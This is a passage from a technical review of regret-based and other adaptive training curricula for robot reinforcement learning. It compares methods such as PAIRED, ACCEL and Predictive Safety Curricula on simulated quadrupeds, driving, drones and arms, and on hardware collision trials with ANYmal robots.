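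When ACCEL scored levels by learning progress, the change in return since the last visit to a level, its results were much like those of easy-only training. On Go1, this version had the highest success rate of any method at quarter difficulty, 64.0%, but only 40.4% on held-out terrain. ACCEL did better on held-out terrain for every robot when it used positive value loss instead. The choice of score can therefore matter most on terrain unlike the training levels, and testing on random levels would not show this effect.

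### PAIRED does better with edited levels

PAIRED did worse than Robust PLR at quarter difficulty on four robots. It reached the top group only on Spot, where all fourteen curricula were within 3.8 points of each other. It also took the most computing time, because simulating the antagonist almost doubled it.

PAIRED's problem seems to be its learned generator, as in the mazes. Gilewicz and colleagues tested a version of PAIRED that kept the antagonist's estimate of regret but used ACCEL's edits to produce levels. Its average success on held-out terrain was higher than ordinary PAIRED's on all five robots. On Go2, it averaged 29.6%, compared with 10.0% for ordinary PAIRED.

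Behavioural cloning, the other proposed fix, had inconsistent results. Having the protagonist imitate the antagonist changed success at quarter difficulty by at most 1.3 points. When the two policies imitated each other, the protagonist succeeded on only 0.2% of Go2's quarter-difficulty levels. On Spot, however, mutual imitation had the best results on every test set, including 23.2% success on held-out terrain, compared with 9.9% for uniform randomisation.

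The methods ranked in a fairly similar order at quarter difficulty on W01-TEK, Go1, Go2 and Barkour, but their order on Spot was unrelated to the others or even partly reversed. Results on one robot are therefore a poor guide to another, and a team with a new robot would have to run its own comparison. On Go1 and Barkour, this would also take long training runs, because success rates there were still rising after a billion steps.

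### What counts as success

A robot can fail an attempt without falling, because some commands make it turn while walking, which can leave it close to its starting point. Gilewicz and colleagues calculate that even by following its commands perfectly, a robot would cover the required distance on only about 70% of Go1's and Go2's levels, 62% of Spot's and 95% of Barkour's. Terrain-CL's 62.3% on Go1 is therefore close to the limit, while its 60.1% on Barkour leaves much more room for improvement.

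The success rate also does not measure safety. A robot that stumbles and recovers counts the same as one that walks smoothly, and the score does not reflect how hard a robot lands when it falls. For every robot except W01-TEK, the simulation includes collisions only at the feet, so a shin that would hit the edge of a real stair passes through the simulated one. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether a curriculum reduces the leg contact that matters on a robot such as ANYmal.

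Go2 and Spot crossed even the narrowest trenches less than half the time, whichever method trained them. Both robots are blind, so they can react to a trench only after a foot has dropped, whereas a robot with a camera might slow down beforehand.

The best curriculum solved 43.5% of full-difficulty levels on W01-TEK and 19.1% on Go1, but no curriculum solved more than 5% on the other three robots. Some of these levels may be impossible for a blind robot. The benchmark did not calculate the best possible return, so the remaining regret is unknown. All the tests took place in simulation.

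### Changing gravity and motor strength

Chang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Discrete Environments*, varied the physics rather than the terrain. They trained six simulated bodies in MuJoCo, from a one-legged hopper to a humanoid, while varying gravity and motor strength by up to 30% in either direction. For a swimming body, they varied the thickness of the fluid instead of gravity.

They then made the conditions harder in three stages. The mildest test weakened the motors by 22%, which is within the training range. The middle test weakened them by 45% and raised gravity or fluid thickness by 11%. The hardest test kept the motors 45% weaker and raised gravity or fluid thickness by 33%.

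The table gives each method's average score over the six bodies. A score of 1 equals the best average any method achieved on the unmodified body. The methods include CLUTR, a version of PAIRED whose generator works with a compressed description of the level space.

| Method | Mild test | Middle test | Hardest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| PLR | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
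| Robust PLR | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| ACCEL | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| PAIRED | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| REPAIRED | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| CLUTR | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.21 |

ACCEL did best on average in all three tests, and PAIRED did worse than domain randomisation. But the gains were small except in the hardest test, where even ACCEL lost about 60% of its normal performance. Chang and colleagues averaged the scores over five training runs but did not report how much the scores varied between runs, so differences of a few hundredths may be due to chance.

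The researchers expected larger gains from these methods. One likely reason for the small differences is that few training levels were impossibly hard. Every method kept most of its performance when the motors were 22% weaker, so random sampling must have produced many levels the robot could learn from. In the quadruped benchmark, by contrast, uniform randomisation often produced terrain that the robot could not cross.

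The training levels also did not get steadily harder, judging by their average gravity and motor strength. Both averages followed similar paths under all the methods, including ACCEL, so it is hard to attribute ACCEL's lead to a gradual rise in difficulty. ACCEL may have led because it chose useful combinations of settings, which the averages would not reveal.

### Crossing an intersection in CARLA

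Driving is closer to the original concern with hazards, because other road users can behave dangerously. In 2024, Brunnbauer, Berducci and colleagues, in *Scenario-Based Curriculum Generation for Multi-Agent Driving*, applied a regret-based curriculum to cars in the driving simulator CARLA. They described the traffic in Scenic, a language in which a designer can leave details of a scene open for a program to fill in. The learner had to cross an intersection along a given route. The curriculum could change five things:

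- whether the route went straight on, left or right
- how many other vehicles were at the intersection
- how fast they tried to go
- whether they kept a safe distance
- whether they obeyed traffic lights

Like REPAIRED, the method has a trained generator and a buffer of earlier scenarios. But it has no antagonist, because it estimates regret from the learner's own attempts, using maximum Monte Carlo. A general-purpose optimiser uses these estimates to choose the settings for new scenarios. The learner also trains on new scenarios, whereas REPAIRED uses them only for scoring.

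The generator moved towards straight routes, fewer vehicles and better-behaved drivers. This is plausible when the learner is a beginner, because maximum Monte Carlo gives a scenario a high score only if the learner has already done well on it at least once. Returns during training were higher than with PLR or domain randomisation, but some of the difference must have come from the easier scenarios.

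Brunnbauer and colleagues therefore also tested all three methods on the same 12 held-out scenarios. Performance was similar early in training, but later it fell less with the new method and PLR than with domain randomisation. The experiment used three training runs per method and only 150,000 simulator steps, compared with a billion in most of the quadruped runs. It shows that a regret-based curriculum can run in a detailed driving simulator, but it is too small to establish how much the curriculum helps.

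The experiment also cannot show whether the policy became more careful, because the results cover returns and route completion but not collisions. The reward has one part for progress along the route and one for driving close to a target speed. It has no penalty for crashing, so a crash lowers the return only through lost progress or speed. Regret calculated from this reward would treat a collision and a harmless delay of the same length as equally bad. AlignADV reported crash rates, but it chose scenarios by the predicted chance of failure, not by regret.

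Brunnbauer and colleagues did record collisions in a separate experiment without a curriculum, in which four cars shared an intersection. Cars limited to high-level commands had few collisions because a built-in controller kept them in their lanes and avoided most crashes, but they often blocked one another and failed to finish their routes. Cars with direct control of steering and speed collided more, especially early on, but later completed more of their routes.

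### Racing drones

In drone racing, the positions and angles of the gates are a natural way to define a level. Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, train a policy on many tracks in parallel and replace a track once the policy's return on it stops changing. They therefore select tracks by learning progress rather than regret. They note that finding the fastest possible flight for each track would take too much computation, which also makes calculating exact regret impractical.

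The program builds each track by drawing a smooth closed curve and placing gates along it, so there is always a path through all of them. It also limits how sharply the curve bends, which makes it likely that a drone can fly the path. The policy completed 69.8% of the unseen test tracks, compared with 2.4% for an earlier adaptive method and none for policies trained on a single track. On a physical drone, it completed all four test tracks, with lap times 6.6% longer on average than in simulation.

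Green and colleagues scored performance as the success rate divided by the lap time. Using gates at random positions and angles instead of smooth tracks cut this score by about half. Replacing finished tracks at the right time improved the score by about 10% over never replacing them, while replacing them at random lowered it by 3%. As with the quadrupeds, producing suitable levels mattered more than choosing when to use them. The comparison did not include PAIRED, PLR or ACCEL, so it does not show how well regret would work for drones.

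### Robot arms and language-driven robots

For robot arms, the difficulty often lies in the first steps. A robot that has to pick up a plug and insert it into a socket may never succeed by chance, in which case its return is always zero and it has nothing to learn from. Curricula for these tasks therefore often start an attempt partway through. *DemoStart*, a 2024 paper by Bauza, Chen and colleagues, does this for an arm with a three-fingered hand:

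1. The program saves the state of the simulator at every step of a few human demonstrations.
2. It picks the task's normal starting point and eight saved states from one demonstration, ordered roughly from hardest to easiest.
3. It runs the policy four times from the hardest state. If all four attempts fail, it moves on to the next state. If all four succeed, it draws a new set.
4. When some attempts succeed and others fail, it runs 50 more from that state and trains on them.

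The test in the third and fourth steps is a rough measure of learnability. A state with a true success rate of 50% passes it 87.5% of the time, and one with a rate of 5% passes 19% of the time. A similar pass-or-fail rule did worse than p(1−p) in JaxNav but beat PLR and ACCEL.

With 20 demonstrations, the policy learned to insert the plug in 99.6% of simulated attempts, while ordinary reinforcement learning with the same reward never learned the task. Bauza and colleagues then trained a second policy to do the same from camera images. On the real robot, it lifted the plug in 97% of attempts and inserted it in 64%. These results support training on tasks that the robot can sometimes do, but the experiments did not test regret.

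According to Bauza and colleagues, Tao and colleagues also tried PLR on manipulation, combining it with starting states from demonstrations. *Empirical Reset Pose Curriculum for Multi-Step Manipulation Task* (2026) uses saved states without regret scores. It trains a simulated arm on tasks such as opening a drawer, and when an episode ends, it restarts from a saved state 30% of the time.

Vision-language-action models are robot policies that take camera images and written or spoken instructions as input. A literature search found no tests of regret-based curricula on them. Researchers have trained such models in generated scenes, but the reported benefits came from more varied scenes, not from choosing scenes by regret. Estimating regret for these models would also take a lot of computation, because each scored attempt requires rendering images and running a large network many times. The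 level space would have to cover instructions as well as scenes, and in ATLAS's grid world, almost all random combinations of the two were unsolvable.

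## Have adaptive curricula reduced collisions on real robots?

In trials by the robot manufacturer ANYbotics, an adaptive curriculum method called Predictive Safety Curricula (PSC) reduced lower-leg collisions on two of the company's four-legged robots. PSC chooses training conditions by predicted harm, not by regret. A literature search found no hardware test of a policy trained with PAIRED, prioritized level replay (PLR) or ACCEL, so whether regret-based curricula reduce collisions on real robots is still an open question.

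### How PSC chooses what to practise

Ovinnikov and colleagues calculate the safety cost at every time step as the sum of three terms:

- a tilt term, which rises once the torso leans more than 60°
- a folding term, which rises once part of a leg comes within 35 cm of the centre of the body
- a contact term, which adds 1 for each thigh or shank that touches something with a force above 1 newton

The weights give leg contact more influence than tilt. A robot lying on its side would get 0.5 from the tilt term, half as much as for one light touch of a shank. The contact term also does not depend on severity, so a graze and a hard blow count the same.

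A neural network called the safety critic predicts the cost still to come,

G_t = Σ_{k≥t} 0.99^(k−t) · c_k,

where c_k is the cost at step k. The robot takes 50 steps per second, so a cost two seconds away has a weight of about 0.37. The critic predicts 32 quantiles of G_t, values that divide the possible outcomes into equally likely bands. PSC averages the two highest, which approximates the average over the worst 5% of outcomes. This is conditional value at risk (CVaR), applied to costs instead of returns.

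Suppose the cost on staircase A is always 1, while on staircase B it is 0 in nine attempts out of ten and 8 in the tenth. The average cost is higher on A (1 against 0.8), but the average over the worst 5% of attempts is higher on B (8 against 1). PSC would therefore favour B, where harm is rarer but more severe.

The predictions affect training as follows:

1. After each episode, the program averages the critic's worst-case prediction over all the time steps. This gives the episode's score.
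2. For each combination of terrain type, difficulty level and speed command, it averages the scores of up to 128 recent episodes.
3. It calculates a priority, with 70% of the weight on this average, 20% on how long ago the robot last practised at that difficulty level, and 10% on how few scored episodes the level has had.
4. It draws 70% of new episodes in proportion to priority and the rest uniformly.
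5. It also stores random events from earlier episodes, such as a particular friction value or push. When an episode calls for such an event, the program reuses a stored one 40% of the time, favouring those with high scores.

Each terrain type keeps a fixed share of training. A standard terrain curriculum decides which difficulty levels are available, and PSC starts prioritising only after that curriculum reaches the top level. PSC does not change the reward or the policy's training algorithm, and the robot does not need the critic after training. The reward already penalises falls and collisions, so practising more often where they happen gives those penalties more influence on the policy.

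### Ranking by harm and ranking by regret

Predicted harm and regret can put the same levels in opposite orders, as in this invented example:

| Level | Learner's predicted cost | Lowest possible cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope that the robot climbs too slowly | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Step whose edge hits the robot's shank | 6 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Push that no policy can withstand | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Ranking levels by regret puts the slope first, and ranking them by predicted harm puts the push first. Neither puts the step first, although it is the only level where practice could prevent harm. Subtracting the lowest possible harm from the learner's harm would rank the step highest, but that requires knowing the safest policy for every level, which is as hard to find as the policy with the best return. On many levels, the safest policy would also be to stand still.

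Regret on the step is small because the contact barely changes the reward. *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Li and Hutter, 2026) uses a reward of this kind to train ANYmal D, an ANYbotics robot. Following the commanded speed perfectly adds 1 per second, and a leg in constant collision subtracts 0.001 per second. A shank collision that did not slow the robot or make it fall would barely affect regret under this reward, even if regret were calculated exactly. A designer could raise the penalty, but would then have to decide how much speed to give up to avoid a collision. PSC avoids that decision in the reward, although its designer still has to weigh one kind of harm against another in the safety cost.

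Predicted harm has an advantage over practical estimates of regret, such as learnability, when a hazard is survivable but the learner has never survived it. Those estimates usually miss such levels, but PSC scores them highly because the learner keeps getting hurt there.

### Could PSC get stuck on impossible levels?

However, a high score does not show whether the harm was avoidable. A curriculum that favours tasks with low reward has the same weakness. Li and colleagues tested one while training a simulated ANYmal D to walk at speeds of up to 4 metres per second. The curriculum kept choosing speeds at which the robot consistently failed, and the robot learned little from them.

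PSC limits how much practice goes to impossible levels in several ways. It does not prioritise terrain by harm until the robot has progressed through the standard curriculum, and by then the hardest level is unlikely to be impossible. Each terrain type gets a fixed share of practice, so an impossible staircase cannot take practice away from slopes. Uniform sampling and the other two parts of the priority also limit how often one level can appear. Suppose a terrain type has ten levels and a single speed command. One level is impossible and has the highest predicted cost, the other nine have almost no predicted cost, and all ten score halfway on the other two parts. The impossible level then gets about 30% of the practice on that terrain type, compared with 10% under uniform sampling alone and all of it under a generator that only maximised failure.

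The random events have weaker protection because the terrain curriculum does not restrict them. An unusually strong push could stay in the buffer because it always knocks the robot over, so the designer's limits on the size of pushes are the main safeguard. Ovinnikov and colleagues did not measure how many of the replayed events were survivable.

Another approach is to replay the moments before an accident. *SEA-Nav* (2026), a method for training four-legged robots to navigate among obstacles, often ends an episode when the robot collides and restarts it from about two seconds earlier. At that point the robot has not yet touched the obstacle and can probably still avoid it. Early in training, most episodes continue after a collision so that the robot can learn to reach its goal, but restarts become more common as it improves. Each collision that ends an episode carries a penalty, which keeps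 the policy from benefiting from repeated crashes.

### Small gains in simulation

Ovinnikov and colleagues first compared PSC with three other curricula on a simulated ANYmal-D: the standard terrain curriculum alone; learning progress, Li and colleagues' method, which favours tasks where the average reward has recently risen; and PLR, a well-known replay method. They used PLR's original score, which does not generally correspond to regret, so the comparison does not test PSC against a curriculum that maximises regret.

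Each method had six training runs of about 590 million steps. An episode counted as a failure if the torso touched anything and as a success if the robot lasted 40 seconds, however far it walked. On a test set weighted towards difficult terrain, the failure rate was 4.8% with PSC, 6.2% with learning progress and 7.7% with PLR. With an even larger share of difficult terrain, the rates were 6.7%, 7.2% and 9.2%. PSC also had the highest average success rate when the researchers doubled the noise in the robot's observations. Its lead over learning progress ranged from 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points across the six test conditions.

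The second comparison used ANYmal-X, a robot built for places with a risk of explosion, where protecting the lower legs from impacts is particularly important. The robot had to climb a staircase and reach a goal, so standing still counted as a failure. The six test settings combined increasing speed with harder stairs. The table shows success rates over three training runs.

| Curriculum | Average of six settings | Hardest setting | Average after distillation |
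|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.71% | 57.75% | 86.72% |
| PLR | 86.92% | 59.11% | 87.06% |
| Learning progress | 87.04% | 59.88% | – |
| PSC | 88.45% | 62.46% | 87.76% |

Distillation trains a "student" policy to imitate the trained "teacher" policy, and the student is what goes onto the robot. After distillation, PSC led PLR by 0.7 points, less than the spread between training runs. Every method succeeded close to 100% of the time on the easiest stairs, so the differences came mostly from the harder ones.

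### Which part of PSC matters?

Ovinnikov and colleagues varied how PSC ranks training conditions and measured average success over the six ANYmal-D test conditions. Ranking by learning progress gave an average success rate of about 92.3%, judging by the reported differences between the two methods.

| Ranking | Average success | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost, worst 1% | 92.25% | 2.88 |
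| Predicted cost, worst 5% (PSC) | 93.05% | 1.14 |
| Predicted cost, worst 10% | 91.80% | 2.06 |
| Predicted cost, worst 20% | 91.28% | 1.31 |
| Predicted cost, average | 90.40% | 2.54 |
| Measured cost, worst 5% | 91.38% | 3.17 |

The 5% version beat learning progress, the 1% version matched it, and the others did worse. So ranking by predicted harm is not enough by itself to beat a good curriculum based on reward, at least by this measure of success. Results also vary enough between runs that part of the 5% version's lead may be due to chance. Ovinnikov and colleagues say their results do not isolate the benefit of using the worst outcomes.

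The critic identifies dangerous situations. Time steps in the top 10% of its scores were followed by a torso collision within two seconds 6.9 times as often as the average time step, so they included about 69% of all the time steps that preceded such a collision. For thigh and shank contacts, the rate was 2.8 times the average.

It is less clear how these predictions changed the policy. Late in training, PSC and learning progress divided practice among the terrain conditions in nearly the same way. Averaged over three runs, moving about 3% of the practice to other conditions would have made the two distributions identical. Either a small shift in terrain has a large effect on the policy, or much of the effect comes from the replayed events. No experiment tested these two explanations separately.

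### Trials on a step and a staircase

In the first hardware test, an ANYmal-D walked over a step 25 cm high and 40 cm deep at a commanded speed of 0.7 metres per second. Ovinnikov and colleagues trained three policies with each of three curricula, and every policy crossed the step 100 times. They marked the contacts by hand in recordings of the trials. The table gives averages per 100 crossings for each curriculum, with the spread between its three policies.

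| Outcome | Standard curriculum | Learning progress | PSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossings with a shank collision | 25.7 ± 9.1 | 29.0 ± 5.3 | 10.7 ± 4.9 |
| Foot scuffs | 31.0 ± 24.6 | 14.3 ± 1.5 | 29.0 ± 9.6 |

PSC cut the rate of crossings with a shank collision by 63% relative to learning progress, and it did better than both learning progress and the standard curriculum in all three sets of matched training runs. Each method had only three policies, and the evidence that PSC is better is stronger in the comparison with learning progress (a difference of about four times its standard error) than in the comparison with the standard curriculum (2.5 times).

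PSC produced twice as many foot scuffs as learning progress. The safety cost covers thighs and shanks but not feet, so scuffs did not make PSC more likely to select a condition. Ovinnikov and colleagues suggest that the policy shifted contact from the shank to the foot. That may be an improvement, since feet are meant to touch the ground, but a scuff on a stair edge can precede a stumble. The standard curriculum's average of 31.0 scuffs is hard to interpret because the count varied so much between policies.

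The second test, on a fixed staircase, compared a policy trained with the standard curriculum to one trained with PSC. Each policy ran 50 trials of going up and down. The standard policy hit a shank in 33 trials, with 41 collisions in total, and got stuck once. The PSC policy had no shank collisions and finished every trial. In this test, foot scuffs also fell, from 14 to 7.

No collisions in 50 trials is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 6% per trial, which is still far below 33 in 50. Training is a larger source of uncertainty, because the step test showed that policies from the same curriculum can differ a lot, and the staircase test compared only one policy from each curriculum. The trials also used only one staircase, so the result may not hold for stairs of another shape.

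The two policies climbed at practically the same average speed, so the PSC policy did not avoid collisions by slowing down. It was safer but not more cautious. A task where the robot could be safe only by going slowly would test whether PSC also produces caution.

The hardware results also show that success rates can reveal little about contact. On the simulated ANYmal-D, PSC's average success rate was less than 1 percentage point higher than that of learning progress, while on the real step it had about a third as many crossings with a shank collision. The policies came from different training systems, but regardless, a measure that counts only torso contact would miss most of the difference in shank collisions. The simulated quadruped benchmark by Gilewicz and colleagues has a similar limitation.

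### What other robots have shown

Ovinnikov and colleagues trained and distilled PLR policies for ANYmal-X but did not include them in the hardware trials. Wang and colleagues came closest to testing regret on hardware. They ran a physical robot using a curriculum that combined PAIRED's regret signal with realistic maps, but reported no success rate for that run.

The simulated results give some indirect evidence about collisions, because a run counted as successful only if the robot reached its goal without one. The full method succeeded more often than training without a curriculum, and its successful runs took slightly more steps (36.99 versus 36.41). This pattern is consistent with safer, slightly slower driving. But regret alone does not explain the gain in success, almost all of which disappeared without the realistic maps.

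Most other adaptive curricula used to train policies for real robots choose levels by success rate or learning progress. Yu and colleagues considered regret for their off-road vehicle but used the success rate, which they say is effective and takes little compute. In *Environment as Policy*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2024) trained a second policy to rearrange the gates of drone-racing tracks, rewarding it for tracks of moderate difficulty. The resulting racing policy flew real tracks it had not been trained on. Li and colleagues' learning-progress policy ran on a real ANYmal D at up to 2.5 metres per second on stairs, slopes and gravel. They did not run their PLR policy on the robot, and they reported no collision counts.

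*A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) provides larger simulated comparisons with PLR. Its method keeps a fixed list of starting situations, records the success rate p over the last 100 attempts at each, and weights them by approximately

p^(κt) · (1 − p)^(κ(1−t)).

The method trains most on tasks whose success rate equals the target t, and κ sets how strongly it favours them. With t = 0.5 and κ = 2, the formula becomes p(1−p), or learnability. With about a million simulated robots training in parallel, the method reached 73% success on 13 kinds of terrain, compared with 54% for PLR. On a task where a robot arm screws a nut onto a bolt, it reached 70%, compared with 5% for PLR and 6% for uniform sampling. The comparison with PLR, like the other two on legged robots, used PLR's original score, so it did not test a better estimate of regret.

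The same method then trained policies for a real robot arm. They succeeded in 18 of 48 attempts at the nut and bolt (89% in simulation), 30 of 49 at inserting a rod (93%) and 47 of 50 at fitting a gear (96%). The sharp drop on the first two tasks shows why a lead in simulation cannot replace a hardware test. *A Balanced Data Diet* reports no collisions or damage in these trials, and every policy on the real arm came from the same curriculum.

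Apart from PSC, the most direct evidence of reduced harm to a real robot comes from Liang and colleagues' parkour comparison, which did not use regret or count impacts.

A search for PSC by name found only the original paper, published in September 2026 and written entirely by employees of ANYbotics, which makes the robots. Another group could repeat the ANYmal-D simulations, which use a public benchmark, but the policies in the hardware trials came from ANYbotics' production software. An independent test would therefore probably need a different robot and a new safety cost. It could also add a comparison that is still missing, by counting collisions as policies trained with Robust PLR or ACCEL cross the same step.
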